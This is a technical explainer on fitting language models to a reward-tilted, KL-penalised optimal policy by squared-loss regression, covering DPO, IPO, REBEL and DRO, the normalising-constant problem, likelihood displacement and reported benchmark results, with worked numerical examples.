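# Fitting a language model to a reward-tilted distribution by squared-loss regression

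## The distribution to be fitted

Squared-loss policy fitting methods fine-tune a large language model that already writes fluent text, using a reward function that scores its responses. They start from a formula for the probability that the best possible fine-tuned model would assign to each response. They then use least squares to move the model's probabilities towards those given by the formula. The standard approach to the same goal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) that draws fresh responses from the model throughout training. Regression can also use responses collected beforehand, which makes it simpler to run and takes less compute. The formula is hard to use directly because it contains one unknown number for every prompt, and much of the research is about how to avoid or estimate that number.

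### Reward and penalty

A prompt x is the text a model receives, and a response y is the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produces in return. A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response, so any language model is a policy. The model works token by token, and the probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

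where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the i-th. Given a finished response, one pass through the network yields log π(y|x) as a sum of N logarithms. The regression relies on this being cheap.

A reward function r(x, y) returns a single number for the quality of a response. It can be a fixed metric, such as the share of test cases a program passes, or a reward model, which is a second network trained on human judgements.

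The policy that maximises average reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among the responses that tie for the top, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In practice this collapse makes text repetitive and less fluent, and they cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A better reward function would not prevent it, because even a perfect one has a single best response or a few. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for producing only the best response when a user asks for a translation, for example, but they answer that a full distribution allows developers to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

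The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is positive for a response that training has made more likely and negative for one that training has made less likely. The KL divergence averages it over responses drawn from π, and is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the KL-penalised objective is then

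$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and training maximises its average over prompts. The weight β > 0 sets how much reward must be on offer to justify a given departure from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for the penalty besides diversity: a learned reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and the penalty holds the policy near that text.

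### The optimum in closed form

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Both terms of J are averages over π, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not add up to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that:

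$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

Here Z is the normalising constant, or partition function, and π* is the tilted policy. Substituting Z(x)π*(y|x) for the denominator turns the objective into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The remaining term is a negative KL divergence, which reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum, and β log Z(x) is the best score any policy can reach on that prompt.

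*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) takes the result from 2008 work on minimum relative entropy, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to whole trajectories of an agent. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian inference, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. Their interpretation separates choosing a bad target, because the reward doesn't capture what people want, from approximating a good target badly, which can happen in a regression however good the reward is.

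A response that has zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent π* exactly.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Let β = 1.

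| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | Log-ratio of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, so log Z = 1.027. Dividing the column by Z gives π*. Response C, the least likely at the start, becomes the most likely, but A keeps almost a fifth of the probability despite having the lowest reward.

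This compromise maximizes the objective J. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so J = 0.7. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 5 = 1.609, so J = 0.391, which is worse than not training. The tilted policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, so J = 1.027, which equals β log Z, as the derivation requires. A smaller β tilts the distribution more. The probability of C rises to 0.80 at β = 0.5 and is 0.35 at β = 2.

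### The missing constant

Researchers train a model towards π* instead of using its formula directly because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Sampling from π* by adjusting the reference model's next-token probabilities runs into the same problem at every step. In the token-level version of the formula, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) restate in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, the correct adjustment to each token depends on a sum over all the ways the response could continue.

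Sampling looks like a way out, since Z is also an average:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\right].$$

Z can be estimated by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them and taking the mean of exp(r/β), but the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest rewards. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, response C alone supplies more than 99.99 per cent of Z. C is common enough there to appear in any sample of reasonable size, but in a real model the best responses may be very rare, and an estimate that misses them is far too low. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs roughly 10^40 samples.

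The problem is manageable because Z depends only on the prompt once π_ref, r and β are fixed. Z is a sum over all responses, so it has the same value for every response to a prompt. It does not involve the trained policy π, so it stays constant throughout training.

Z differs between prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Then Z = 1.344 and log Z = 0.295. The response with reward 1 should have a log-ratio of 1 − 0.295 = 0.705, so training should make it more likely. On the original prompt, a response with the same reward should have a log-ratio of −0.027, so training should make it very slightly less likely. The two log-ratios differ because Z also depends on the rewards of the other responses the reference model could have written.

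For the same reason, adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves π* unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the example multiplies both Z and every reweighted probability by exp(5), and this factor cancels when the reweighted probabilities are divided by Z.

### From formula to regression

Taking logarithms of the closed form and solving for the reward gives the equation on which all the methods build:

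$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

It holds for each response separately. If Z were known, one could replace π* with the model in training and penalise the squared error:

$$\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

This is ordinary regression, with β times the log-ratio as the prediction and r − β log Z as the target. The responses can come from π_ref, the current model or an old dataset, because the equation does not depend on their source, although the choice of responses affects the result considerably. Z cannot be dropped from the target. In the example, the policy would then need "probabilities" of 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478, which no model can produce because they sum to more than 1. The task is therefore to match log-ratios to rewards without knowing Z.

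Wu and colleagues note that when the responses are sampled from the policy being trained, the gradient of the regression's squared error is a constant multiple of the gradient of KL(π‖π*), which is what RLHF minimises. If the responses come from any other distribution, the two gradients differ, but both losses are still zero when the policy equals π*.

### Preferences and the logistic loss

Much of the available data contains no rewards, only choices: an annotator reads two responses and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model connects choices to rewards by assuming that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward,

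$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) likens this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. In the example, annotators who followed the model would prefer C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731. People's choices do not always fit the model, because they can form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) that no assignment of rewards reproduces.

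Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, substitutes the equation for r into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses share a prompt, so β log Z drops out of the difference. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood to pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l then minimises the logistic loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

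If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is enough data, the minimum is again π*. On any single labelled pair, however, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, however large it already is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as an alternative to DPO. IPO uses a squared loss, which pulls the same gap towards a fixed number. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives that number as 1/(2β).

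### Five squared-loss methods

IPO is one of five methods that recur throughout. REBEL, from Gao and colleagues, and direct reward optimisation (DRO) both regress on the rewards themselves. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) designed DRO for data with one scored response per prompt, where the score might be a user's thumbs-up. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, and quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, also work with single responses, but first convert the raw feedback into a number between 0 and 1.

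IPO, SPPO and QRPO replace r with other quantities, which changes the tilted policy they fit. REBEL and SPPO repeat the fit, each time replacing π_ref with the latest model. In the table, the prediction is β times the log-ratio of one response or, for IPO and REBEL, β times the difference between the log-ratios of two responses.

| Method | What it regresses onto | How it handles Z |
|---|---|---|
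| IPO | Difference between two responses' win rates (the probability of beating a response from the data); in practice, the recorded preference label | Z cancels within the pair |
| REBEL | Difference between two responses' rewards | Z cancels within the pair |
| DRO | Reward of one response, minus a baseline | A value baseline V(x), trained alongside the policy, learns β log Z |
| SPPO | Win rate of one response against the current policy, minus ½ | The constant ½ replaces β log Z |
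| QRPO | Quantile reward of one response (the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher), minus β log Z | Z has the exact value β(exp(1/β) − 1) |

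## Cancelling the normalising constant with pairs of responses

DPO and IPO avoid the term β log Z(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt. REBEL, Gao and colleagues' method, does the same using rewards instead of preference labels.

### The derivation and the algorithm

For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the tilted policy satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

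Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

In the three-response example, C has reward 2 and correct log-ratio 0.973, while A has reward 0 and correct log-ratio −1.027. The rewards differ by 2 and so do the log-ratios, as the equation requires with β = 1.

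REBEL works in rounds. In round t the current policy π_t takes the place of the reference policy, and training minimises the squared difference between the two sides:

$$L_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right)^2\right].$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts. For each one, draw a response y from π_t and a response y′ from a base distribution μ.
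2. Score both responses with the reward function and store their log-probabilities under π_t.
3. Starting from π_t, adjust the model's parameters by gradient descent to reduce the squared error.
4. Use the resulting model as π_{t+1}.

The base distribution can be a fixed dataset, such as answers written by people, or π_t itself. Gao and colleagues drew both responses from π_t in their summarisation experiments and their first chat experiment.

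The gradient explains what training does to a pair. Let e be the predicted difference minus the reward difference. The gradient of the squared error is then

$$2\beta e\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big).$$

At the start of a round both log-ratios are zero, so e is minus the reward difference. If y has the higher reward, gradient descent pushes log π(y|x) up and log π(y′|x) down with equal weight. This weight is larger when the rewards are further apart, and it shrinks as the predicted difference approaches the reward difference.

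REBEL needs neither the critic nor the clipping used in PPO. As usually applied to language models, PPO keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which estimates the expected reward. It also clips probability ratios to discourage large updates.

### Zero error gives a mirror-descent step

Suppose training reduces the error to zero on every possible pair of responses to a prompt. Then β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − r(x, y) must have the same value for all responses. Call that value c(x). Solving for π gives

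$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_t(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{c(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, c(x) must equal −β log Z_t(x), where Z_t is the normalising constant with π_t as the reference. The fitted policy is therefore proportional to π_t exp(r/β). There is no need to compute Z_t, because the network's output probabilities sum to 1 by construction.

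This update is a step of mirror descent, an optimisation method that repeatedly maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. Average reward is linear in the probabilities π(y|x), so the approximation is exact. When KL divergence measures the distance, the step maximises average reward minus β KL(π‖π_t), and the solution is the tilted policy.

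Known results about mirror descent then apply to REBEL. The gap to the best achievable average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The gap grows only with the natural logarithm of the number of possible responses, which is about 1,082 for 10^470 responses. No round lowers the average reward, and bounded rewards keep successive policies close together. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that supervised learning cannot ensure zero error everywhere. They also prove a weaker guarantee, which requires only a small average error on the training distribution but depends on coverage.

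### One Gauss–Newton step gives the natural policy gradient

REBEL is also related to an older reinforcement learning method, the natural policy gradient. The ordinary policy gradient is the direction in which average reward rises fastest per unit of change in the parameters. Parameter changes of the same size can alter the policy a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by measuring step size by the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

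The connection comes from the Gauss–Newton method, which solves a nonlinear least-squares problem by replacing the prediction with a linear approximation and solving the simpler problem exactly. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π_t(y|x) with respect to the parameters, and let δ be the change in the parameters. To first order, the log-ratio of y is g(y)ᵀδ, and REBEL's loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\,(g(y)-g(y'))^\top\delta-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\right)^2\right].$$

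This is linear regression, with the difference in gradients as the inputs. Ordinary least squares gives

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))(g(y)-g(y'))^\top\big]^{\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big],$$

where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which also works for matrices that have no ordinary inverse.

When both responses come independently from π_t, the expression simplifies. The average of g(y) under π_t is zero, because probabilities always sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. The cross terms between y and y′ therefore vanish. The first expectation becomes 2F, where F = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. The second becomes 2E[g(y)r(x, y)], twice the ordinary policy gradient. The factors of 2 cancel:

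$$\delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(y)\,r(x,y)\big].$$

This is the natural policy gradient with step size 1/β. If y′ comes from a different distribution, Gao and colleagues get the same form, with F averaged over both distributions and the reward measured relative to its average under π_t.

The Fisher matrix has one row and one column for every parameter, so it is far too large to invert for a model with billions of parameters. REBEL avoids inverting it by taking ordinary gradient steps on the squared loss. The equivalence is exact only for a single Gauss–Newton step, which REBEL does not take in practice. With finite data, pairing also reduces the random variation in the update, because the reward of y′ acts as a baseline for the reward of y.

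### REBEL's results in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tested REBEL on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won. SFT is the supervised fine-tuned model that the other methods started from.

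| Model size | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 24.9 | 42.7 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 2.8B | 28.2 | 53.7 | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 |
| 6.9B | 45.2 | 68.4 | not tested | 77.6 | 78.1 |

Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison because it also trains on fresh pairs, but it replaces the regression with the logistic loss and uses the two rewards only to label the better response. REBEL beat it by 7 to 8 points. REBEL's advantage over PPO is less certain. REBEL moved further from the starting model than PPO did, with a KL divergence of 32.6 against 29.3 at 1.4B and 29.0 against 27.2 at 2.8B, which may account for some of its higher score. At 6.9B, the PPO figure comes from another paper, and the gap of 0.5 points is smaller than REBEL's standard deviation of 1.74 across three training runs.

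The second set of experiments tested general chat. REBEL raised OpenChat-3.5's score from 7.69 to 8.06 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. APA, an earlier reinforcement learning method used with the same reward model and prompts, scored 7.43. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, REBEL won 17.3 per cent of comparisons after a correction for length and APA won 14.7 per cent. Without the correction, APA won 14.2 per cent and REBEL won 12.8 per cent.

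Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained with both REBEL and DPO on the best and worst responses according to a reward model. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9 per cent to 44.9 with DPO and to 48.3 after one round of REBEL, while the uncorrected rates were almost equal, at 41.6 and 41.8. A second round of REBEL raised the length-corrected rate to 50.0 per cent and the uncorrected rate to 48.5, and a third round left both almost unchanged. The score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 after the first round to 30.4 after the second and 30.0 after the third. Gao and colleagues suspected overfitting to the training prompts.

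### Later comparisons

In later tests, REBEL's accuracy was close to that of its rivals, but it needed a lot of memory. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Five of the seven authors had also worked on REBEL. With the 7B model, REBEL solved 74.6 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 test, against 74.4 for PPO and 73.2 for GRPO, a widely used method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. REBEL took 14.7 hours, and the other two took over 20.

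REBEL processes both responses of a pair in the same update. At its peak, it used 98.8 per cent of the available memory, compared with 92.8 for PPO and 77.8 for GRPO. In a test with contexts of 16,384 tokens, it ran out of memory even though the model had only 1.5 billion parameters. This memory use is a serious drawback for training on long chains of reasoning.

Matrenok and colleagues compared REBEL with DPO, their own QRPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length. They trained 225 models per method, each with a single fit against a fixed reference policy, so they did not test REBEL's repeated rounds. On length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, REBEL was within 1.5 points of DPO in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and 7.3 points behind in the fourth. On LeetCode programming problems, it passed 26.1 per cent of test cases, against 30.2 for DPO and 32.7 for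 QRPO. It favoured long answers less strongly than DPO and SimPO did, which was an advantage. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that turning a carefully designed reward into preference labels brings the tendency to favour long answers back.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) builds on the same subtraction but treats the reward function as a noisy substitute for the annotators' true one. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), inspired by REBEL, applies regression to video models. Its main method, which regresses on rewards within a group of responses, did better than a version that kept Z in the target and estimated it by sampling.

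### What subtraction discards

Subtraction removes Z, but also any information about the overall level of the two log-ratios. Suppose the data for the three-response example contain only A and C. The loss is minimised when C's log-ratio exceeds A's by 2. The correct values for A and C, −1.027 and 0.973, satisfy this, but so do −3 and −1, which make C less likely than before training.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL | J |
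|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Tilted policy | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| Log-ratios −3 and −1 | 0.025 | 0.902 | 0.074 | 1.049 | 0.844 | 0.205 |

The last policy has zero training error, yet it scores worse on the KL-penalised objective than the untrained model. The policy gives 90 per cent of its probability to B, a response that does not appear in the data. The loss would be the same even if B had a reward of −10.

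Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that, in general, multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the DPO and IPO losses unchanged. The same is true of REBEL's loss. In the example, that number is 0.139. One more pair, containing B, would determine the probabilities, because the differences among all three log-ratios would then be known and only one set of values would make the probabilities sum to 1. With a real language model, however, almost every possible response is missing from the data.

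The KL penalty in the original objective should rule out such policies, since it covers all responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the paired loss does not preserve this protection. They show that an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the data leads to exactly the same DPO loss.

The second objective can have a very different optimum. Each response contributes π log(π/π_ref) to the KL divergence, and this quantity is lowest when π has fallen to 1/e, or 37 per cent, of π_ref. The full penalty also counts unseen responses that gain probability, which offsets the reduction, but the restricted penalty leaves them out. Pipano and colleagues prove that if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data, every response in the data ends up with at most 37 per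 cent of its reference probability. For instance, if B's reward in the example were 2, log-ratios of −3 and −1 would be the optimum of the restricted objective. Their proof concerns DPO, but the same algebra applies to REBEL because both losses depend on the same difference.

Training can still end at a good solution. Suppose a model stored a separate score for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Gradient descent on the pair would raise C's score by 1, lower A's by 1 and leave B's unchanged. C would become more likely, and the result would be the tilted policy, because B's reward happens to lie halfway between the other two. In a neural network, however, all responses share parameters, so an update computed from two responses also changes the probabilities of the others.

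### Measured falls in likelihood

In practice the probability of the better response often does fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. Their theoretical analysis covers a family of paired losses that includes DPO, IPO and REBEL, but their experiments use mainly DPO, with some repeated for IPO.

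In the simplest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and variants such as "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. IPO gave similar results.

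A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If these two token vectors are similar, little of the difference points towards the preferred token's vector, so that token's score barely rises. Other tokens may align better with the difference and take probability from the preferred token, so training on a pair of refusals can make a model comply.

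For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2,$$

and a higher value predicts a larger fall. They tested this by training on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Preferred responses became less likely in the sets with the highest scores and more likely in those with the lowest. Pal and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that the cause was a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other, but edit distance did not predict the falls in these tests.

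The most worrying result is that safety training can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself, marked refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one.

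REBEL should suffer less from such pairs, because two similar refusals usually earn similar rewards, so the regression target is close to zero. IPO's target depends only on the label, however similar the responses are. This prediction is based on the form of the losses, and the experiments with DPO and IPO do not test it.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) documents the same pattern on test data as well as training data. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, the log-ratio of preferred responses under DPO rose briefly and then fell. The harm depends on where the probability goes. A mathematics problem has fewer correct answers than an ordinary chat question has acceptable ones, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made mathematical reasoning worse. To check where the probability goes, *Gradient-Gated DPO*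 (2026) proposes measuring the log-probabilities of paraphrased and reformatted versions of the preferred response as well as the original. If they all fall, the model has widened the gap by suppressing responses in general.

### Remedies

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of their safety data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate no longer fell. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more, so the remedy meant discarding at least 85 per cent of the data.

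Another remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping selected text likely. Pal and colleagues proposed this for the preferred responses, and in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment such a term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. Jiang and colleagues instead apply it to the reference policy's training data. In the three-response example, a very small weight on such a term would select, from the policies that fit the pair of A and C, the one that leaves B at its reference probability of 0.3. The resulting log-ratios, −1.04 and 0.96, are almost correct, but only because B's correct probability happens to be 0.292. If B had a reward of −10, its correct probability would be close to zero, but the term would still hold it at 0.3.

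Pipano and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a penalty whose contribution from each response is lowest when that response's probability has not changed. This removes the incentive to lower the probability of both responses. Their method, SquaredPO, still uses a logistic loss despite its name. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. But changing the penalty also changes the optimum, which is no longer the tilted policy.

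Other methods change the training signal. ACPO limits changes to the preferred response's probability, so training mostly adjusts that of the rejected response. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a regularisation term that kept the likelihood of preferred responses roughly constant under DPO. Neither method restores the missing information about how far each log-ratio should move.

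Matrenok and colleagues argue for giving each response its own target instead of setting a target for the difference between two responses. If both responses are much better than the model's usual output, both should become more likely, but a paired loss begins by making the weaker one less likely. A regression on single responses could make both more likely, but it needs a value for β log Z(x).

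## Learning the normalising constant from single responses

Most user feedback on chatbots is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response, with no rating of a second response to the same prompt. Each record then holds a prompt, a response and a reward, for instance 1 for thumbs up and 0 for thumbs down. Richemond and colleagues argue that such data is cheaper and far more plentiful than preference pairs, which usually come from paid raters. They add that as models improve, raters find it harder to choose between two good answers. With only one response per prompt, we can't cancel β log Z(x) by subtracting one response's target from another's, so the term stays in the regression target and has to be estimated.

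### DRO's joint loss

DRO learns the missing term. A value baseline V(x), a network that reads only the prompt, takes the place of β log Z(x), and the policy and the baseline minimise the same squared error:

$$L(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here μ is the distribution the responses were sampled from. It could be an older model and need not be known. The loss is zero when π is the tilted policy and V(x) = β log Z(x). This solution is unique if μ and π_ref can produce exactly the same set of responses.

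Let e be the residual, the quantity inside the inner brackets. If θ denotes the policy's parameters and φ those of the baseline, the gradients for one record are

$$\nabla_\varphi L=-e\,\nabla_\varphi V(x),\qquad \nabla_\theta L=-\beta\,e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

A positive residual means that the reward is higher than the baseline and the log-ratio together account for. Gradient descent then raises V for that prompt and also makes the response more likely. The policy's gradient splits into two parts:

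$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\left[(r-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The first part is an ordinary policy gradient with the reward measured relative to V. The second part pulls the log-ratio towards zero and so acts as the KL penalty. The second part's average equals the gradient of the KL divergence only when the responses come from the current policy.

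The practical algorithm, DRO-V, repeats four steps on a fixed dataset:

1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. Compute V(x), the log-ratio and the residual e for each record.
3. Update the baseline with the gradient −e∇V(x).
4. Update the policy with the gradient −e∇log π(y|x), which is the true gradient divided by β.

Training needs no new responses and no reward model. The division in step 4 removes a factor of β from the policy's gradient. The baseline's gradient has no such factor, and leaving it in the policy's would slow the policy's training when β is small. Richemond and colleagues found that this rescaling worked better in practice, though it has no effect at their default of β = 1.

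### What an inaccurate baseline does

In ordinary policy-gradient methods, a baseline is optional. The average of ∇log π(y|x) is zero when responses come from the current policy, so subtracting V reduces the gradient's variance without changing its average.

DRO's responses come from μ, and under μ this average is generally not zero. In a model that stores a separate score for each response, the component of the average for the score of response y is μ(y|x) − π(y|x). If V is too low by an amount c, the gradient descent direction gains an extra term c(μ − π), which moves the policy towards μ whether μ is good or bad. If V is too high, the extra term moves the policy away from μ. Removing V therefore biases the gradient.

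The three-response example, with β = 1 and data drawn from the reference policy, shows the size of the effect. The table gives the policy that minimises DRO's loss when V is fixed.

| Fixed V | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.307 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| 1.027 (the correct value) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.128 | 0.801 |

With V = 0, the target probabilities sum to 2.793, and the least-squares fit stays too close to the data. With V = 2, they sum to only 0.378, and most of the surplus probability goes to C. C is the rarest response in the data, so an error there adds least to the loss. C is also the best response, but only by coincidence. In a language model, the surplus can go to responses that are missing from the data, whatever their quality.

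Richemond and colleagues bound the damage. For a given policy π, the baseline that minimises the loss is

$$V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

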